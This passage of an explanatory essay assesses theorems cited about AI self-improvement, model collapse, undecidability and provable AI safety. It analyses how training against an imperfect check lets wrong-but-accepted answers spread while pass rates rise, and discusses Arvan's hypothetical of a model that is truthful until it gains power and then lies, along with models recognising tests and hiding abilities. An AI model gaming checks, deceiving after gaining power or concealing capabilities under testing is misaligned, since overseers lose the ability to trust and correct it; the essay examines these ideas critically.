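If α stays constant and the model can fit any mixture exactly, each round removes a share α of the gap between the model and the truth, so the model converges to *P*. With α = 10%, 0.5% of the original gap remains after 50 rounds.

With α = 0 and unlimited samples, the best fit to *Q*ₜ is *Q*ₜ itself, so nothing changes. With *N* samples per round, the expected diversity, measured as the probability that two random draws differ, is multiplied by 1 − 1/*N* each round, as is the variance of the bell curve. Zenil also uses the *data processing inequality*, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about their source. A model that trains only on its own samples therefore cannot gain information about *P*.

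In the case Zenil calls most realistic, αₜ tends to zero as the system becomes more autonomous. Each round adds a random error to the model's mean, and the outside data pull the mean back towards the truth. If α stays at 10%, the expected squared error settles at about 5 times what a single round adds, and at 1% it settles at about 50 times. If αₜ tends to zero while the random errors stay the same size, the squared error keeps growing until the data's range limits it.

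The assumption about the random errors is essential. In the experiments with accumulated data, the share of real data also tends to zero, falling to 1% after 100 generations. The error still stays bounded in the theorem because the training set grows and keeps the old data.

Without random errors, the outcome depends on how fast α falls. If it takes the values 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, 1% of the original gap remains after 99 rounds, and the gap eventually vanishes. If it takes the values 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half the gap remains forever. The revised preprint states the general rule that the gap closes if the shares add up to infinity, and concludes that the share in any one round is not decisive.

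### The step to "AI cannot self-improve"

According to Web Directions, the blog post said the preprint had proved recursive self-improvement in language models to be "mathematically impossible". But the preprint says, "The results do not prove that all forms of recursive self-improvement collapse." It exempts systems that keep receiving outside data, work from fixed axioms or have an independent test of success.

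However, Zenil encouraged a broad reading in the first version by arguing that a system able to improve itself without people would in effect have an α close to zero. This premise connects the theorem to predictions of runaway self-improvement, but no theorem supports it. In the revised version, Zenil drops the premise and says that a highly autonomous system could keep looking for outside evidence, for example by designing experiments.

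The revised version also weakens the claim that self-improvement requires "symbolic model synthesis". A transformer would meet this requirement if it built testable models, checked them with tools and kept the improvements. The abstract describes Fable and Astra as no longer purely statistical, so the argument against purely statistical self-training does not directly apply to them.

The data processing inequality is a weaker obstacle than it seems, because a system can become more capable without gaining information in the technical sense. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so working out that move adds no information to the rules. But a program that can do so plays far better than one that only knows the rules. Zenil grants in the revision that more computation can make useful structure accessible without adding information.

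### Training against an outside check

Suppose a model writes many answers to a question, a separate program checks them, and the next model trains only on the answers that pass. Let *a*(*x*) be the probability that the check accepts answer *x*. If the next model reproduces the accepted answers exactly, then

*Q*ₜ₊₁(*x*) = *Q*ₜ(*x*) · *a*(*x*) / (share of all answers accepted).

If the check accepts every answer with the same probability, training is equivalent to the closed loop and nothing improves. Otherwise, answers that pass more often become more common. All the training text comes from the model, but the check's results come from outside it, so the share of human text in the data is a poor measure of α.

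Self-play in games works on this principle. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with random moves and learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. The rules determined the winner of each game. It then beat the strongest existing programs.

The Chinese company DeepSeek applied the principle to a language model in January 2025. Its R1-Zero model trained on its own solutions to mathematics and programming problems. Simple rules compared the final answers with known ones, and software ran the code against tests. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model had already learned from human text in pretraining, but this stage needed no human-written solutions.

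An outside check can also help AI systems improve the way developers build AI. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (May 2025), Gemini models proposed changes to programs, and automatic tests measured the results. One change made part of the software used to train Gemini 23% faster and shortened the training by 1%. That gain is small, but it shows that AI can contribute to its own improvement. The machine-checked proofs of 2026 are weaker evidence of this, because Lean was used there to check the finished proofs, and we can infer little from that about how the models learned.

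An experiment in Zenil's revised preprint supports the same conclusion. A learner saw the first eight bits of a sequence produced by one of 48 hidden programs, then accepted one more bit in each of 14 rounds. When the learner supplied these bits from its own best guess, it ended with 53.8% accuracy on later bits and identified 2.1% of the programs. When it received the true bits at random positions, it reached 99.0% accuracy and identified 87.5% of the programs. It identified every program when it could ask for the bits it was least sure about. In all three cases, the learner's theory fitted all the evidence it had accepted, so consistency with that evidence didn't show whether the theory was right. The true bits are new data, though, and a check that only accepts or rejects an answer provides much less information, at most one bit per verdict. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand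 attempts, it needs about a thousand attempts to get one success it can learn from, and if it never succeeds, it has no correct answer to imitate.

### Where no cheap check exists

In the first version of the paper, Zenil claims that the impossibility results hold wherever a formal, executable environment does not define the truth. This claim is too strong, because an imperfect check can still provide outside signal. But imperfect checks carry their own risk, as the formula shows.

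Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right, 1% are wrong in a way the check always accepts, and 69% are wrong in ordinary ways. The check accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the ordinary wrong ones.

| Rounds of training | Right | Wrong but always accepted | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% | 69% |
| 1 | 77% | 3% | 20% |
| 3 | 95% | 4% | under 1% |
| 10 | 91% | 9% | almost none |
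| 33 | 48% | 52% | almost none |

The model improves a lot at first and then gets worse, while the share of answers that pass the check rises throughout. Developers who watched only the pass rate would not notice the decline. To detect it, they would need a second, independent check on at least a sample of the answers.

Even formal checks have this weakness. Unit tests can miss a bug, and a proof checker will accept a correct proof of a statement that does not express the intended problem. If the check is a language model, it may miss the same errors as the model it judges. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that models which revise their work using only their own feedback usually stop improving after a few rounds, and often fail to correct an error even when someone points out where it is.

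Many important tasks have no quick and reliable check. A proposed theory of quantum gravity is hard to test, and the effects of a new policy may take years to appear. Experiments and human judgement still provide information from outside the model, but they are slow and expensive. None of these theorems shows how fast a system could improve under those conditions, or whether skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to tasks without a check.

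## Undecidability results cited against superintelligence and safe AI

Three theorems by Kurt Gödel, Alan Turing and Henry Rice, from the 1930s to the 1950s, limit how far anyone can check in advance what a program will do. Such checks would help make AI safe, and developers of a self-improving system would want to run them on each new version. In recent years, writers have cited the theorems as proof that machines will never surpass people, or that nobody can guarantee the safety of an AI system. The theorems hold for every computer, however powerful, but they probably hold for people too, and they do not rule out a proof about one particular program. Newer theorems about neural networks have led to similar headlines.

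### Three theorems about programs

The *halting problem* is to decide, for any given program, whether it eventually stops. Turing proved it unsolvable in 1936. The proof works like that of the time hierarchy theorem. Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of what H predicts, running forever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong about D in both cases, so H cannot exist.

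Rice extended this to any property that depends on a program's behaviour rather than its code, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. Salvo's *Cannot Compute* gives the example of whether a program ever prints the number 3. No checker can decide this for all programs, because any program P can be turned into a new one that runs P with its output switched off and then prints 3. The new program prints 3 if and only if P stops, so a perfect checker for printing 3 would solve the halting problem. The argument also works with "deletes all your files" in place of "prints 3".

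Gödel's first incompleteness theorem (1931) applies to *formal systems*, which are sets of axioms and rules of proof that a computer could apply. If such a system is consistent and includes ordinary arithmetic, there are true statements about whole numbers that it cannot prove. Turing's result gives a short proof for systems that prove only true statements. Arithmetic can express statements such as "program P never stops". If the system could prove or disprove every such statement, a computer could solve the halting problem by searching through all possible proofs until it found one that settled the question for P. So there is at least one such statement that the system can neither prove nor disprove. That statement is true, because if the program stopped, the system could use a record of its run to prove that it does.

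### A limit that people share

InternetUA's *Межа суперінтелекту* (September 2026), which relays reports by RBC-Ukraine and the science site Futura, claims that Turing's theorem refutes the "technological singularity". It argues that the theorem would apply to any artificial general intelligence, since that would be a computing system. The article describes the singularity as the idea that machines will learn to solve any problem, and the theorem does refute that. But a superintelligence only has to solve far more problems than people can, and the theorem doesn't limit machines to the problems people can solve.

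If a computer could in principle simulate a human brain, the theorem applies to people too, so it can't show that machines are less capable than people. Some writers reject that premise. In Mind Matters' *Programmer* (2024), an excerpt from a 2023 book chapter, the programmer Winston Ewert argues that people know when a program will halt and computers do not. The Riemann hypothesis is a counterexample. It is true exactly if a certain known inequality holds for every whole number. A short program can test the inequality one number at a time and stop at the first failure. For 167 years nobody knew whether that program would ever stop. The 2026 proof of the hypothesis, found with Claude's help, implies that it runs forever.

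According to Mind Matters (2025), Ewert also argues that an algorithm can only create algorithms less sophisticated than itself, which would rule out a series of ever better AI systems. A similar limit does exist, since a program that writes another and then runs it can, given enough time, compute everything the second program can. But this limit allows enormous improvement. By the same standard, AlphaZero's training program was already as capable as the champion-level chess player it later produced, even when it was still making random moves.

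An earlier article, Mind Matters (2024), raised the possibility that people are "halting oracles", non-mechanical beings that can tell whether a program will stop. It cited results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, of which people solved about 85% and the best algorithm only 30%. No score on a finite set of puzzles can support this idea, because a program that stores all the answers could match it. The gap also closed within months, when an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% in December 2024.

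The best-known argument that people escape these limits comes from the philosopher John Lucas (1961) and the physicist Roger Penrose. Suppose a person's mathematical ability is equivalent to some formal system F. Gödel's method produces a statement G that means, in effect, "F cannot prove G". If F is consistent, G is true and F cannot prove it. Lucas and Penrose argue that the person can see that G is true, so the person can do something F cannot.

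The standard objection is that the person has only seen that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that too. To drop the "if", people would have to know that their own reasoning is free of contradictions. In its summary of the debate, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2026) traces back to Turing the objection that people cannot be certain of this.

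Harper (2026), in *Infinities, impossibilities, and the man in the white linen suit*, cites Gödel's theorem against the assumption that intelligence is a matter of scale. Incompleteness does not disappear with scale, because a larger set of axioms has unprovable truths of its own. Human mathematicians have proved a great deal under the same limit, and so have AI systems. Some of the AI proofs settled questions that people had failed to answer for decades.

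### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan do not try to separate people from all machines. They prove that an AI system cannot have three properties at once, and the result depends on exactly how they define them:

- An *AI system* receives an instance of a task and either solves it or abstains, for example by answering "don't know".
- The system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim, so that for every instance it either answers correctly or abstains. If it uses randomness, any answer that it gives with a probability above zero must be correct.
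- A set of people *trusts* the system if every one of them assumes that it is accurate.
- The system has *human-level reasoning* if it can solve, with a probability above zero, every instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The theorem states that an accurate and trusted system cannot have human-level reasoning. It covers checking programs, planning, and deciding whether a route exists through a network.

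The simplest proof concerns a system A that always finishes its work. It uses a program that queries A about whether the program itself always stops. If A answers yes, the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops at once. A "yes" would therefore be false, so an accurate A never gives it, and the program stops. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can follow this argument to the correct answer, which A cannot give. A longer version also covers systems that may run forever or use randomness.

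The proof is correct, but the person's advantage comes from observing A, not from being human. Suppose the program instead asks Alice, a careful programmer, whether it will stop. If she types "yes", it runs forever, and if she types anything else, it stops. Alice never makes false claims, so she cannot type "yes", but her colleague Bob, who trusts her, can prove that the program stops. By the paper's definition, Alice would lack human-level reasoning. Another AI system could do for A what Bob does for Alice, and solve the instance that A cannot.

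Panigrahy and Sharan anticipate the reply that developers could train a new version of A to solve the troublesome instance, but the new version would have a troublesome instance of its own. They also prove a version with a time limit: for any number of steps *T*, some program provably does not stop within *T* steps if A is accurate, but A needs almost *T* steps to reach that answer. In another version, A may state probabilities that are wrong by up to 0.25. Some program then stops with at least 99% probability, although A always abstains.

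They acknowledge that these are worst cases, that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and that looser definitions of the three properties may be compatible. The definition of human-level reasoning is especially demanding, because failing on a single instance violates it.

### Whether anyone can prove that AI is safe

InternetUA also cites Rice's theorem as proof that no AI can fully check another AI and guarantee its safe behaviour. The theorem shows that no checker gives the right verdict on *every* program, but it doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. For example, Salvo points out that a program whose first line is "PRINT 3" will obviously print 3.

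Engineers avoid the theorem's limit by writing a program and its proof together. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. The program has about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof has about 200,000 lines. The proof assumes, among other things, that the hardware works correctly.

Another solution is to reject every program that the checker cannot prove safe. Linux does this with small programs that users want to run inside its kernel. The checker rejects some harmless programs, which Rice's theorem makes unavoidable. The same policy deals with Panigrahy and Sharan's extension of their theorem to harmful behaviour, because a program written to contradict its checker is never approved and so never runs.

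Rice's theorem does not apply to a single forward pass of a finished model, because the pass always ends and the number of possible prompts is finite. With 262,144 possible tokens and a context window of 256,000 tokens, the number of prompts has about 1.4 million digits. Testing them all is infeasible, but the problem is still decidable. A proof can also cover many inputs without trying each one. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units each. They also showed that this type of verification is NP-hard in general.

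A language model with a trillion weights is tens of millions of times larger than those networks. It also lacks a specification, because nobody has mathematically defined "safe" for everything people might ask of it. If the model is part of an agent with unlimited outside memory, Rice's theorem applies again. These are serious obstacles to proving that a given system is safe, but the lack of a specification is a different problem from undecidability.

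The philosopher Marcus Arvan reached a similar conclusion without using Turing, Rice or Gödel. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an essay from early 2025, he calls *alignment*, the effort to make AI act on human values, a "fool's errand". He compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie. Both rules fit all the evidence available before that moment, so according to Arvan no research could have told them apart. (The date has passed, but one can always choose a later one.)

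This is the problem of induction, which affects every prediction. For example, a law of gravity that changes next January also fits all past observations. The argument shows that a finite number of tests cannot give certainty, but it doesn't show that tests provide no evidence. Testers can also tell a model that the date is later than it is, though it is harder to fake a situation in which the model has power over humanity. Arvan rightly notes that models can recognise tests and hide what they can do.

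Arvan writes that his proof also defeats attempts to understand a model from the inside, because any evidence comes from a tiny share of the situations the model could face. Observations do have this limit, but a proof about the weights would cover all inputs, as in the aircraft networks. Arvan's conclusion is milder than "fool's errand" suggests, since he thinks AI can behave acceptably if people use policing, deterrence and social incentives, as they do with one another.

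### Networks that exist but cannot be computed

Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, proved a limit on neural networks themselves. They studied problems such as medical scanning, where a computer must reconstruct an image from fewer measurements than the image has points. Many images fit the measurements, so standard methods choose the one that minimises a certain formula. For every problem of this kind, a network exists that gives the right answers on the given samples, but the theorem states that training may be unable to find it.

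More precisely, for any whole number *K* above 2 and any number of samples *L*, there is a class of such problems with these properties:

| Accuracy required | Can an algorithm produce the network? |
|---|---|
| *K* digits | No, and a method that uses randomness cannot guarantee success with a probability above one half |
| *K* − 1 digits | Yes, but no fixed amount of training data is always enough |
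| *K* − 2 digits | Yes, with only *L* training samples |

Here "*K* digits" means an error of at most 10^−*K*.

A small example shows how a problem can have a good answer that no computer can reliably find. Suppose the measurement is *ax* + *by* = 1, where *a* and *b* are close to 1, and the task is to find the solution with the smallest |*x*| + |*y*|. The answer is close to (1, 0) if *a* is slightly larger than *b*, and close to (0, 1) if *b* is slightly larger. A computer can read any finite number of digits of *a* and *b* before answering. If all the digits read so far agree, it cannot determine which number is larger, and reading on until they differ may take forever because they may be equal. Any answer it gives at that point will be off by about 0.7 or more in at least one of the two cases.

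Replacing the 1 on the right with 0.004 moves the candidate answers to about (0.004, 0) and (0, 0.004). The point halfway between them is 0.0028 from each, so two digits are easy to get, though three are still impossible. Colbrook and colleagues use more elaborate problems, in which even the digit before the impossible one requires unlimited data. In their experiment with *K* = 3, two types of network had errors of about 0.003 and 0.0026, and more precise data did not reduce the errors.

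The practical importance therefore depends on *K*. If the error appears only in the sixth decimal place, no doctor would notice it. But the experiment also included a class with *K* = 1, where the errors were about 0.3 and 0.26. The theorem doesn't show which case is closer to a real scanner.

The theorem's connection to Turing and Gödel is looser than the University of Cambridge suggested in its press release, which attributed the inherent limitations of AI to a "century-old mathematical paradox" they discovered. The theorem holds even for an imaginary machine that can solve the halting problem, because the machine would still lack exact information about the input. My example contains no neural network, and a person with a calculator would fail for the same reason.

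The press release adds that not all AI is inherently flawed, and the paper also contains a positive result. Under conditions typical of magnetic resonance imaging, an algorithm can compute stable networks whose error shrinks exponentially as the number of layers grows.

*Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that no algorithm can perfectly minimise the error of a certain small network. The theorem is about finding the exact weights that reach the minimum, which developers do not need to do. It does not show that the network's outputs must be bad.

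### Systems that no single procedure can learn

*Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* (Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko, 2024) examines what computers can learn about systems that change over time, such as oceans or the brain. It was published in *Nature Communications* in July 2026, two years after it first appeared. Each system follows an unknown rule *F* that turns each state into the next, and the learner sees pairs of states, before and after one step.

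The learner tries to find the *spectrum* of the system's Koopman operator, which describes how measurements of the system change from step to step. Roughly, the spectrum is a set of numbers λ, each with a pattern that is multiplied by λ at every step. With monthly data, a pattern that halves every month has λ = 1/2, and a yearly cycle has a complex λ whose twelfth power is 1.

For two broad classes of systems, the paper proves that no learning procedure approaches the correct spectrum for every system in the class, even with unlimited data. No randomized procedure can guarantee success with a probability above 50% either. For each procedure, the proof constructs a system on which it fails. At any moment the procedure has seen only a finite amount of data, so one can alter the system in a way that still fits those data but changes the spectrum. Once the procedure moves towards the new spectrum,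 one alters the system again. The alterations converge to a single system on which the procedure switches between two answers forever.

For one of the two classes, a computer can learn to predict the next state as accurately as desired, and the long-run pattern is the only thing it cannot learn. This class consists of smooth rules on an interval, with a common limit on how steep they can be, so joining the measured points with straight lines gives a good approximation of any of them. Saying that a computer "cannot learn the system" would therefore overstate the result.

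Even the spectrum can be learned if the procedure may take several limits in succession, and three are enough for any continuous system. The learner first lets the number of observations grow without bound, then the number of measured quantities, and finally shrinks the error tolerance to zero. This is little help with a finite data set, because the learner cannot tell when one stage is complete. But if the system preserves volume, as an idealised frictionless system does, and the learner knows how abruptly *F* can change, one limit is enough and the algorithm also provides error bounds.

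Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko applied their method to satellite data on Arctic sea ice. The method took less than a second to train on a laptop and was more accurate than IceNet, a neural network with 44 million weights, for forecasts more than one month ahead.

The University of Cambridge announced that there are problems which "even the most powerful AI cannot reliably solve", and suggested that the same instability may explain why chatbots make things up. Antipov (2026), in *У ИИ действительно нет пределов?*, reported the study under a headline saying that AI will never solve some tasks. The article is more careful than its headline, noting that the study does not prove where chatbots' errors come from and that the hardest problems are unsolvable within the chosen method.

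The headline is true if a "task" means using a single procedure to find the spectrum of every system in one of these classes. No person or conventional program can do that either. The theorem does not identify any particular ocean, brain or robot that AI cannot learn to predict. It also does not apply directly to a chatbot with a fixed context window, because such a chatbot has finitely many possible states. According to the paper, one algorithm can compute the spectrum of finite-state systems at a known rate.
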